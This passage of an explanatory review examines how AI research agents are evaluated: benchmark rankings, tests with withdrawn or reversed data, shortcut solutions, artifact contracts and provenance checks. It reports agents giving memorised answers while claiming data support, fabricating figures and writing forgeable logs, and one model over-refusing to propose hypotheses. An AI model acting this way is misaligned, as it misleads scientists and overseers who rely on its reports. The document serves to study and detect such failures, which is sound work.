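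The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but a researcher couldn't use that number to tell which answers were wrong. The agents' own confidence didn't help either. It averaged 32% and was no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so a researcher with one of these results would have to check it some other way.

### Does the order of models change between fields?

DISCERN gives the best evidence here on whether models trade places. It has 203 tasks based on real data from eight areas of the life sciences, including clinical genetics, CRISPR screens and protein stability. The tasks have three levels. In the first, the agent checks whether a dataset is fit to use. The second involves analyses with traps, such as a default setting that runs without error and returns a complete-looking but wrong result. In the third, the agent receives a file of evidence and may propose a hypothesis,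 which three other models then criticise. Huang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the three levels in each area, then average over the areas. These are five of the eight models:

| Model | Overall | Checking data | Verifying analyses | Forming hypotheses | Hypotheses proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.1 | 86.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 4 of 22 |
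| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 17 of 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 15 of 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 51.0 | 15 of 22 |

The order of the models changes between areas. Huang and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models come in the same order in all eight areas and averages 0.125 if the order is random. For the correctness of analyses, W is 0.39, which means the rankings in two areas have an average correlation of only about 0.3. For how well conclusions reflect the limits of an analysis, W is 0.57. The ranking by amount of text processed is much more stable, with a W of 0.90 to 0.95. Some of the instability must be noise, since each area has few tasks, but a single model's results also vary widely. GLM-5.3 scored 100 for checking protein data and 3.5 for verifying analyses of CRISPR screens.

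The hypothesis column needs the most careful reading. GPT-6 Astra has the highest hypothesis score of the eight models but proposed a hypothesis in only one of 20 eligible tasks. The grading gives partial credit for declining with a good reason, and in 14 of its 19 refusals Astra gave an explicit reason based on the evidence. Declining may be sensible, but someone who chose Astra for its top score and wanted hypotheses to test would get almost none.

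The data-checking scores are a real example of the weighting problem. Only 8 of the 79 datasets are clean controls, and most of the rest have planted defects. By type of dataset, Astra scored 91 out of 100 on the problem cases but 42 on clean data, because it often rejected data that were fine. Claude Opus 5 scored 84 and 71. If half of a lab's datasets were clean, the weighted averages would be about 67 for Astra and 78 for Opus. Opus would lead once roughly a fifth of the datasets were clean, though eight clean datasets are too few to fix that crossover point precisely. The ranking clearly depends on the mix of good and bad data that the benchmark's designers chose, and few labs will have the same mix.

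### The case for a profile, and the reply from the general factor

Huang and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate scientific agents on specific tasks and decisions instead of relying on an overall score. A capability profile makes this possible and lets each user apply their own weights. For systems A and B, the profile is the first three columns of the table.

The case against a single score is stronger when the systems differ in kind. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes predictive models, agents that carry out research on a computer, laboratories that choose and run their own physical experiments, and integrated "AI Scientists" that also form and revise hypotheses. AlphaFold, a predictive model, has supplied structures for more than 200 million proteins, but people normally choose such a model's problem, training data and measure of success. It is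 hard to see how a single scale could usefully compare AlphaFold with a system that writes literature reviews.

Defenders of a single score can argue that most of a profile is redundant, at least for general-purpose models, because one general factor accounts for most of the variation between them. DISCERN partly supports this, as GPT-4.1 came last of the eight models at all three levels. Combining scores also reduces noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a ranking of models across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. Each entry in a profile is noisier because it rests on fewer tasks. For example, Astra has the highest score for the novelty of its hypotheses, but that score comes from a single hypothesis.

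I think this reply is right about broad comparisons, such as the progress of models over several years or the gap between strong and weak ones. It doesn't apply to choosing between a few good systems.

 

Suppose that, of every 100 units of variation across all models, 75 come from general ability and 25 from task-specific abilities. A buyer's shortlist will contain only systems of similar general ability, so the general part might shrink to 5 units while the specific part stays at 25. General ability would then explain 5 of the 30 units of variation on the shortlist, or a sixth. The top three models in DISCERN roughly resemble such a shortlist. Their overall scores are within 2.5 points of each other, but their scores for forming hypotheses differ by almost 10, and the number of hypotheses they proposed ranges from 1 to 17.

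The general factor also doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust a system, because it compares models with each other rather than measuring how good their work is. In DISCERN, only 0.6% of the evaluations at the hypothesis level earned a perfect score, so a scientist still has plenty to check even with the best-ranked model. A profile can help the scientist focus on the weaker stages of the work. But its entries are also averages, and a high one doesn't show whether the 9% error rate in the researcher's paper came from a real experiment.

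## Does a high score show that a system used the evidence it was given?

A score for correct answers doesn't directly measure grounding, which depends on what the system would have reported if the evidence had been different. The 9% error rate in the researcher's paper is grounded only if the paper would have reported 11% had the logs shown 11%. If it would have reported 9% either way, the figure isn't grounded, even if it is correct.

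### What each kind of evidence can support

Retrieved papers can support claims about what other people have found, but Beneventano and colleagues consider retrieval too weak for claims about performance, such as the 9% error rate, which need executed code. Even for claims about the literature, a system has to find the right source. The Awesome AI Auto-Research Team cites a figure of 40.1% for how often ScholarCopilot, a section writer, was correct in its first choice of citation. A correct citation doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey organised around verification. A review can describe every study accurately and still reach the wrong overall conclusion, for instance because negative results are rarely published.

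Executable code and data can support the number itself. If the researcher reruns the training script and gets 9%, this shows that the script produces 9% on those images, but not why. Ding and colleagues make this point about programs that search for equations to fit measurements. A test on new data can show that an equation predicts well, but not that it is the true physical law, because other equations may fit equally well.

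A proof assistant gives the strongest support, because a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. However, someone has to translate the original conjecture into that statement, and the proof assistant can't check whether the translation is faithful. A valid proof could be about a slightly different kind of neural network from the one in the paper.

Instruments and simulators can show that a prediction is wrong, but they often check only part of what a system claims. In astronomy, follow-up observations can show whether an agent was right to point a telescope at something, but usually no one checks its interpretation of the resulting spectrum. New physical experiments have a similar limit. Some automated laboratories make a thin film, measure its conductivity and use the result to choose the next film. The measurement shows how well that film conducts, whatever the model predicted,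 but not how films outside the tested range would behave.

Most papers mix several of these. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim can make a nearby claim seem more credible than it should. A successful rerun of the researcher's experiment might make readers more willing to believe the paper's explanation of why slower training helps, even though the rerun didn't test that explanation.

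### Changing the data behind a question

A system can also have suitable evidence and not use it. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by giving agents altered versions of the same data.

They worked mainly with BAISBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives the data from a published biology study and answers multiple-choice questions about it. The data are single-cell measurements, which record how active each gene is in each cell. One question asks which gene marked endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1.

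For each question, Zhang and Li registered in advance a statistic that decides the answer from the data. For this question, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 has the largest difference in the original data. They then made three altered versions:

- The neutral version has the cells and genes in a different order and new labels for the donors. The statistic still favours PECAM1.
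- The withdrawn version has no measurements of PECAM1, so the data no longer decide the question.
- The reversed version swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. The statistic now favours PAX7.

They recalculated the statistic on every altered file to confirm the edit had worked. They also passed all files, including the originals, through the same program to remove traces of the editing. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file.

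All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original data, and all 16 gave the same answer after PECAM1 was deleted. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it as "the only option left". The three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose PECAM1, but reported that the data didn't support an answer. On the reversed data, five runs switched to PAX7 and eleven kept PECAM1.

The benchmark scores every run against the original answer key. After the deletion, all 16 runs got full marks. After the swap, the 11 runs that kept PECAM1 got full marks and the five that followed the data got zero.

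### Why one run cannot establish grounding

On the original data, Opus's run looks like the work of a careful analyst. Zhang and Li prove that even a perfect reader of such a run couldn't establish that it was grounded. Two different agents could have produced the same full record of code, outputs and final answer, one that would have switched to PAX7 if the values had been swapped and one that would have answered PECAM1 anyway. Only the first is grounded, but a grader who sees only the record must give both the same mark.

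A record can still count against grounding, for example if the agent never opened the data file. But to establish grounding, someone has to run the agent again on data that call for a different response. Zhang and Li do this with a measure called *evidence-grounded accuracy*, or EGA:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = k and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = k′ ]

E is the original data, W the withdrawn version and R the reversed version. The agent's answer on each is a, the official answer is k, and k′ is the answer that the reversed data support. flag(W) means that the agent says the withdrawn data don't support an answer. An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly on the original data, reacts when the evidence is withdrawn, and gives the answer that the reversed data support. It can already know the official answer and still get credit if it responds to the data. On the PECAM1 question, accuracy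 is 16/16, but EGA is 3/16 because only the three Haiku runs meet all the conditions.

### What happened across 18 questions

BAISBench has 193 questions of this type, and a single statistic can determine the answer to 22 of them. The original data didn't support the official answer to four of the 22, which left 18 questions from 13 studies. Zhang and Li ran three Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI, three times each, and ran Biomni, a biomedical research agent, once. None of the agents had web access.

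| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

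The three Claude models in Claude Code averaged 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and a short background, so the data added 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was much lower, at 41%. Random variation between runs explains little of this drop, because the neutral edits changed answers no more often than a rerun did.

When the evidence was missing, these models still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of those runs, they reported that the data weren't enough to answer the question, but in 84% of these cases they gave the official answer anyway. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%.

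An agent's responses to the two changes suggest, but don't directly show, how it reached a correct answer. In fewer than half of the Claude models' correct runs, the response changed both when the evidence was removed and when the data were reversed, as it should if the answer came from the data. In about one in five, the agent kept the official answer when the evidence was missing but followed the reversed data, which is consistent with elimination. In a similar share, it kept the official answer both times, which is consistent with recall.

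The ranking of the agents also changes. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly but have the lowest EGA, while Haiku is the least accurate and has the highest. With only six agents, the negative correlation between accuracy and EGA (−0.54) is not statistically significant. Part of Haiku's lead comes from cases where it changed its answer when evidence was missing but didn't mention the gap. On Zhang and Li's stricter version of EGA, which requires the agent to mention the gap, all six agents score between 17% and 28%, and the order remains inverted. This is too little evidence to conclude that weaker models are better grounded, but accuracy was a poor guide to grounding among these agents.

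### Recall or poor analysis?

An agent might fail to follow the data because it analyses them badly, or because it relies on what the model learned in training. To tell these causes apart, Zhang and Li took ten tasks and replaced the gene names in both the data and the questions with meaningless codes, leaving the measurements unchanged.

On these tasks, the Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. Their accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%, so they could do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The GPT models changed in the same way. The experiment makes recall a likely explanation for much of the failure, but it doesn't prove that recall was the only cause, because removing the names also removes other cues.

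The codes helped less when the evidence was missing. Credit for the official answer fell only from 79% to 52%. Agents often checked the three remaining genes, ruled them out, and chose the missing one.

Zhang and Li also used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark with synthetic data, so the models have little to recall. One is to estimate the difference in the strength of a DNA loop between cases and controls. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, Opus's estimate correctly changed sign, from 1.87 to −1.87. But both estimates were outside the permitted margin around the true values, 2.40 and −2.40, so the grader gave Opus zero each time, just as it would have given an agent that ignored the swap.

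Across the four problems, the Claude models' answers changed in the right way 53% of the time. Two runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so unstable analysis seems to be the main limit here.

### Whether graders notice, and what helps

Zhang and Li tested graders by measuring the probability that a run that followed the reversed evidence would outscore one that didn't. This probability should be near 1 for a grader that rewards grounding and 0.5 for one that ignores it. For the benchmark's own score it was 0.11, which isn't surprising because that score compares every answer with the original key.

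The results for model judges are more informative, because the judges also received a condensed record of the agent's analysis. A judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.12 and one based on GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.10. Both had the original key and weren't told that the data had been edited. When the instructions added that matching the key wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, the figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73. Even then, the judges gave some credit to answers whose evidence was missing.

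A different fix worked better for missing evidence. Zhang and Li added an answer option stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude models never chose this option when given the original data, but chose it in 57% of runs when the data were withdrawn. In the withdrawn-data runs, credit for the official answer fell from 77% to 31%. With reversed data, which do support an answer, that credit fell only from 30% to 21%.

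For the synthetic problems, Zhang and Li propose giving credit when an answer changes in the same way as the true value. Opus would then get credit for following the swap even though its estimates were imprecise. None of the three repairs covers all the failures.

### How much weight the 41% can bear

A scientist may be right to distrust data that contradict well-established biology. In one reversed version, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive pigment, from the rod cells of the retina to the cone cells. Sonnet found RHO highest in cones, concluded that the column looked mislabelled, and answered "rods" from known biology. Its suspicion was correct, and an expert might well have done the same. The wording of some questions also favours recall. The PECAM1 question asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and what the study used doesn't depend on the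 edited file.

Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where agents kept the official answer, they never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). Justified suspicion therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most. Even when an agent has good reason to set the data aside, its reader needs to know that it did so. The agents' own reports help with this, although they don't count toward the benchmark's score. When agents kept the official answer on reversed data, they claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of runs, compared with 84% when they followed the reversal.

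The multiple-choice format also accounts for part of the gap between 95% and 41%. Deleting the evidence for one option leaves the evidence against the others, so elimination can be a sound use of the data. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without visible answer options, and finds that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options. Research questions rarely come with four possible answers, so this skill may inflate a benchmark score. But even if every case of elimination counted as grounded, the Claude models' EGA could not exceed 61%, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence.

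The sample is small, so the estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for how often Sonnet 5 followed reversed evidence runs from 30% to 74%. The questions are also unusual, because a third of them are about marker genes, and the Claude models answered 96% of those correctly without data. A model would have less to recall on a new research question, and the experiment with coded names suggests that it would follow the data more closely. The risk is greater when results contradict familiar findings, because a model that relies on recall could miss a discovery.

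### Right answers by other wrong methods

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in tasks without datasets. They studied solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct solution "hacked" if the model used a shortcut, such as guessing a formula, instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Eliminating listed answer options doesn't count as a hack. GPT-4.1 had the largest share of hacked solutions among its correct ones, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, at 8.2%. Among all solutions, correct or incorrect, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of those to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

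A panel of models made these judgements and agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 test solutions. It missed 40 hacks and raised 32 false alarms, which is why Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. The rates may not be lower bounds for every model, because false alarms could outnumber misses where hacks are rarer than in the test sample.

A hacked solution can still be reliable. In one problem, a model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes were near 200,162 and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the answer is certainly right. Someone who only needs the primes can therefore ignore the shortcut, though it matters when the problem is used to measure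 mathematical reasoning.

A wrong method does more damage in research because other people will try to extend the result. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the arrival times of light in a simulated detector. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent's result held under the conditions it cited, but its explanation contradicted its own data or went beyond the conditions it had tested. Three agents used almost the same faulty measure, which separated the particles well at 10 metres (0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons) but not at all at 25 metres (0.51 for both). Testing at a second distance exposes this kind of error.

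Eulig also gave five agents a false statement about how the two particles differ, and all five rejected it because their data contradicted it. This is a counterexample to the gene results, though these agents were instructed to calculate the relevant quantity. One of the five then defended its preferred measure by claiming a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although the spread in its data was 6.73 nanoseconds.

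*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents treated evidence in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The agent gathered a result and went on without using it in 68% of the run records, and it revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The study used older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps, including those from its own runs. Because the labels describe single runs, they can't show what the agents would have done with different data.

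Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix this, but they compared only two simple ones. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) gives some evidence that a scaffold can help. It describes DiscoPER, a system that proposes hypotheses about ecological data and tests them on held-back data. One experiment reversed five well-known ecological relationships in the data. Many of DiscoPER's hypotheses had no basis in the data, but its tests rejected most of its proposals, and the surviving findings matched the altered data.

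## What is an artifact contract, and what does meeting one guarantee?

An artifact contract requires a system to save the files another person would need to check its work, and a run without those files doesn't count as complete. This is a cheaper precaution than rerunning the agent on altered data, which is a strong test of grounding but requires someone to prepare the data and pay for the extra runs.

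The idea comes from *design by contract*, an approach to software engineering that Bertrand Meyer set out in the 1980s. Each component of a program has preconditions, which must be true when other code calls it, and postconditions, which it guarantees in return. A square-root function might require a non-negative number and guarantee a result whose square equals that number, within a small error. The program can check both conditions automatically. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the calling code, and if the postcondition fails, the bug is in the function.

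Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that this approach assumes the same input always produces the same output, which isn't true of language models. In Song's version for AI agents, preconditions include the evidence an agent must have before it acts. The promised output becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, and testers run each case several times.

An artifact contract for research consists mostly of postconditions, which are conditions the output must meet. A program can check that a results file exists and has the right format, but no simple test can establish whether a paper's conclusion is true. Meeting the contract therefore guarantees only what its checks cover.

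### The files and gates in pAI/MSc

Abdelmoneum and colleagues don't count a run of pAI/MSc as successful just because it produced fluent prose. They group the files that a run can produce into five bundles:

| Bundle | Examples | Role in the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Paper, literature review, research plan, split between theory and experiments, assessment of results, decision on follow-up work | Basic requirement for a paper |
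| Optional outputs | Compiled PDF, plan for later experiments | Required if the user asks for them |
| Editorial | Style guide, theorem map, revision log, review report and verdict, optional file tracing claims to evidence | Required in stricter runs |
| Operational records | Saved checkpoints, spending, messages between agents | Let people resume or inspect a run |
| Technical work | Experiment designs and logs, proofs, a graph of mathematical claims | Depends on the type of run; later stages check them |

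Users choose how strictly to enforce the list, so a reader can't tell which checks a paper passed just from knowing that it came from pAI/MSc. In the stricter modes, the final gate can also require a minimum score from the system's internal reviewer, consistent dependencies between theorems, and traceable claims.

There are gates throughout the run, and each has its own route back:

- If the literature review suggests that the project isn't feasible, the run returns to the opening debate, where three agents with different goals argue over the research plan.
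- After the theory and experiments, a completeness check can let the run continue, return it to goal-setting because work is unfinished, or return it to brainstorming because the direction looks wrong.
- If the results fail a consistency check, the system does more literature work and plans again.
- If the finished paper fails the final gate, the run returns to the writing stage.

The last route only helps with some problems. Rewriting can add a missing reference to a log, but it can't supply an experiment that never ran. To run the experiment, a person would have to restart the run from an earlier stage, which pAI/MSc allows.

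*WARA* (2026) describes a system for research on wireless networks that sends each failure to the agent responsible for the faulty artifact. It also freezes artifacts once they pass their checks. Later agents can use a frozen artifact but can't change it without another round of repair and checking, so a writing agent couldn't quietly adjust the results to suit the text.

### The five hard blockers

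Before the final gate, a reviewer agent in pAI/MSc reads the draft and looks for five problems, which Abdelmoneum and colleagues call "hard blockers":

1. The introduction states no explicit research questions.
2. The key takeaways have no pointers to evidence.
3. Placeholders or unfinished sections remain.
4. Critical experimental results are missing.
5. Formal claims have neither proof sketches nor records of verification.

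If any of these applies, the review score is capped at 4, so good writing can't offset missing evidence as it could in an average.

Suppose pAI/MSc drafts the paper on slowing down training. The prose is clear, the introduction states a precise question, and the table gives error rates of 12% and 9%. But the text never identifies the runs that produced these figures. The reviewer agent would have given the draft an 8, but the second blocker applies, so the score is 4. If the user set the final gate to require a 7, the draft fails and goes back to the writing agent.

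The writing agent now has to link each result to its source, for example the 12% to the log of run 3 and the 9% to the log of run 7. When it opens the log of run 7, it finds an error rate of 10%; the 9% came from an abandoned run. It corrects the table and the abstract, so the blocker has made the paper more accurate.

But the agent could also have added a pointer to run 7 without opening the log. Every main result would then have a pointer, so the blocker would no longer apply unless the reviewer agent followed the pointer and compared the numbers.

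### What a complete set of files guarantees

Abdelmoneum and colleagues distinguish structural success from scientific success and promise only the first. pAI/MSc always follows the same stages and routing rules, but two runs on the same task may produce different papers. It can guarantee that every required file exists and has a valid structure. The claims in those files may still be wrong, incomplete or already published.

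The other items on their list are divided the same way. The gates apply explicit rules, but the review scores only help decide where a run goes next and don't estimate a paper's chance of acceptance. The system tracks spending, though the final bill may differ. An interrupted run can resume from a saved stage, though it may end differently from a fresh one. People can intervene at many points and remain responsible for judging novelty, correctness and whether the citations are faithful.

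Their report has no controlled test of scientific quality. It gives typical costs and running times, but no figures for how often runs meet even the structural requirements. One of the future studies they suggest would examine how strict enforcement affects completion rates, but not whether it makes the papers any better.

They also give users a checklist to complete before submission: comparing the paper with recent conference proceedings, independently rerunning at least one key experiment, spot-checking the citations and having an expert read the manuscript. The contract can't perform most of these checks.

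### Complete files with false contents

A system can supply every file an artifact contract requires and fill them with false contents. For example, a language model can write a plausible log of a training run that never happened, and the log will pass any check of its existence and format. *AutoRefine* (2026) addresses a similar problem with the reusable rules and tools that agents build from past work. Such an artifact can satisfy its contract and still make an agent fail a task it used to complete, so AutoRefine tests usefulness separately by replaying earlier cases.

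Defenders of contracts can reply that the files let other people discover when a claim is false. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) supports this. It used a language model to look for three kinds of flaw in the work of AI research systems, first from only the paper a system wrote and then from its logs and code as well.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
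| --- | --- | --- |
| Data leakage (test data influencing the training) | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting the best results afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Given only the paper, the detector did about as well as chance. It did much better with the files, but still missed 17% to 33% of the flawed cases and raised false alarms on 22% to 29% of the sound ones.

The reply is weaker if the system can forge the logs, so it matters which part writes them. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a research system whose scaffold records every value the experiments produce. The writing agent can read this registry but can't change it, and the experiment code can't alter the program that measures the results. pAI/MSc has less separation. If the operator runs experiments locally without a container, the generated code runs under the same user account as the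 rest of the system.

### Linking claims to evidence

Even genuine files are of little use if a reader has to search hundreds of them for the source of one number. A provenance trace shortens the search by linking each claim to the sources, code or runs behind it.

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, explain how data-to-paper does this. Before the model writes the results section, the scaffold gives every number in the earlier outputs a unique label. The model must attach the matching label to each number it cites, and a rule-based check returns the text for correction if a label is missing or wrong. If the model derives a number from others, for example by converting a regression coefficient to an odds ratio, it must supply the formula. A reader can then click from a number in the text to the table, then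 to the output file, and then to the lines of code that produced it.

These links show where a number came from, but not whether the analysis made sense. Ifargan and colleagues checked ten papers in which the system had chosen its own question, and found major errors in two. In one, the analysis was correct but the conclusions went beyond it. In the other, the analysis itself was faulty. The system wrote these papers before it had the linking feature, but the tables in all ten correctly represented the output of the code, so links would have led a reader to matching numbers even in the two flawed papers. The reader would still have had to recognise the mistake.

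Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a log of an agent's actions also cannot replace links between claims and evidence. One of their examples is a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine-learning experiments. The goal was to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. In the experiments, accuracy rose but so did the computation, and the paper still presented the result as improved efficiency. A log could record all of those experiments faithfully, but the system lacked a link from the goal to the measurement that should have decided whether it had succeeded.

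Rasheed and colleagues propose judging traces on coverage (whether claims have links), soundness (whether the linked evidence supports them), openness about contradictions, and the effort an audit takes. Linking a claim in the paper on slower training to run 7 without reading the run would improve the paper's coverage, but the link would be unsound.

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research system that tries to check soundness in three steps. First, a reviewer model examines the evaluation code and outputs for problems such as reported numbers that match no output file, or reference answers that the tested model generated. The system then builds a claim ledger, which marks each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim can't count as fully supported while its experiment has an unresolved integrity failure. Finally, a new reviewer with no memory of the project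 compares the numbers in the manuscript with the ledger and the raw files, which should catch a paper that reports 9% when the log has 10%.

The reviewer gets file paths and a goal, not the writing agent's summary, so it has to read the files. By default, it comes from a different model family than the writing agent. ARIS thus examines the contents of files more closely than the hard blockers require, but its first audit can't stop a run and only issues warnings, which later steps take into account.

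Yang and colleagues warn that the audits can't detect every error or fabrication. They document one overnight run, in which the system launched more than 20 experiments, removed unsupported claims and raised its internal review score from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. They don't generalise from this run, and a score from the system's own reviewer would be weak evidence of quality anyway.

### What else a contract can cover

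Suppose the researcher's system had tried slower training in 40 experiments and reported the only one in which it helped. Every number in the paper could link to a genuine log, and the conclusion would still be misleading. Readers could detect this only if the contract required a record of every experiment the system tried, including those left out of the paper.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The AutoResearch Moment*, propose a "research-director bundle" that would do so. Authors would submit it to reviewers along with the paper. It has six parts:

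- an objective sheet, with the goal, budget and stopping rules;
- program boundaries, meaning the system's instructions, tools and permissions;
- a discovery trace of what the system tried, including negative results;
- a verification ledger that separates evidence from agents and evidence that people have verified;
- a provenance bundle listing the benchmark versions, sources and synthetic data that the system used;
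- a role map of who set the goal, ran the search, checked the result and approved its release.

They imagine a paper that reports an average gain of 1.8 points in question answering across 12 languages. With the bundle, a reviewer might accept that gain but reject the broader claim that the method works across languages. The ledger could show that nobody had independently rerun the tests on less common languages where performance fell, and the program boundaries could show translation tools the paper didn't mention.

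He and colleagues would ask for more detail when a system has more autonomy or a paper makes more ambitious claims. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the bundle improves reviewing. They also warn of "governance theater", in which authors complete the checklist without improving the research and reviewers mistake the presence of files for good evidence.

Song's behaviour contracts cover another gap by specifying what an agent should do when evidence is missing. In one example, a program must allocate 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the other's capacity record is missing. A common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. Song's contract requires the program to report insufficient evidence and name the site whose record is missing. If the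 record confirms a capacity of zero, reporting the shortage is correct.

A research contract could apply the same rule to a missing log. This might have helped the agents Zhang and Li tested, which usually gave the official answer even after the relevant measurements had disappeared. But Song's example contains no language model, the numbers in a second example are invented, and Song calls a controlled study the most important next step. A behaviour contract also covers only the situations its writers anticipated.

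### Experiments on enforcing a contract

The best controlled evidence comes from computer simulations of materials. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets up calculations in density functional theory, a method for predicting the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Many of these jobs have several stages. One stage might calculate how the electrons are distributed in a crystal and save the result to a file, and the next might use that file to calculate which energies the electrons can have.

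LatticeMind first writes a contract that lists the stages, the files each stage must produce or use, and the checks that must pass. A rule-based gate then tests the input files before the simulation starts and sends any errors back for repair. Vegh and colleagues compared eight versions of the system on 23 jobs, with three runs per job, using GPT-5.4-mini throughout.

| Version | Runs that passed |
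| --- | --- |
| Model alone | 0% |
| Model with software documentation | 1.4% |
| Documentation and contract | 58.0% |
| Documentation, contract and gate | 79.7% |
| Full system, with repair before the simulation | 100% |
| Full system without the contract | 87.0% |
| Full system without the gate, which also disables repair | 58.0% |
| Repair only after a failed simulation | 71.0% |

The model on its own often left out stages or failed to connect them. A contract that lists every stage and file in advance addresses this problem, which explains the jump from 1.4% to 58.0%. But removing the contract from the full system lowered the result by only 13 points, because the gate and repairs caught many of the same errors. Each run then processed about 26% more text. How much a contract helps therefore depends heavily on what other checks a system has.

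This is good evidence that contracts can help with long technical jobs, but it transfers only partly to research papers. To pass, a run had to produce a physical result close to a known reference value, so the gains went beyond paperwork. But it also had to have the files and connections that the contract asks for. The simulation software also has fixed rules for valid input, while a new research question usually comes with neither such rules nor a reference value.

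For papers, the closest evidence is a smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues. AutoResearchClaw compares the numbers in a draft with its registry of measured values and rejects the paper if a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match. Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten machine-learning topics with and without this verification, making three attempts per topic and keeping the best paper. Three of the ten papers scored high enough for acceptance with verification and five did without it, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

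The system looked better when judged by acceptance alone after it lost its protection against invented numbers. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) had a similar problem when it tried to isolate the effect of locked contracts on agents that rebuild apps. Its pass rate rewarded behaviour that the contracts forbid, and it had too few trials to measure their effect.

Liu and colleagues also give an example of a paper that passed the number check but was still of no use. The system was comparing eight versions of cross-validation, a way of testing models on data held back from training. The experiment was faulty and produced a bias of zero for all eight versions. The zeros were genuine measurements, so they matched the registry, but they didn't show which version worked best. In another run, human guidance prompted the system to check whether the versions produced different outcomes, and the resulting paper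 reported real differences.

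## How does the verifier limit what a system can credibly claim?

AutoResearchClaw's number check could trace the zeros to an experiment, but nothing checked whether that experiment could tell the eight versions apart.

A verification design makes such gaps visible in advance. Besides the verifier for each claim, its stage and the response to a failure, a full design states how independent the verifier is from whatever produced the claim, and what the check costs in money and time. For the paper on slowing down training, part of the design might be:

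| Claim | Verifier | Stage | Independence | Cost and delay | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The error rate fell from 12% to 9% | Rerun of both experiments | Before drafting | New runs, same code | Hours of computing | Return to analysis |
| Nobody has tried the method before | Literature search, then an expert | Before the experiments and before submission | Expert from outside the project | Minutes for the search, days for the expert | Narrow or drop the claim |
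| Slower training helps because the network memorises fewer mislabelled images | Experiment on correctly labelled images, where the benefit should disappear | After the main result | New data, same code | Days | Present the explanation as a conjecture |

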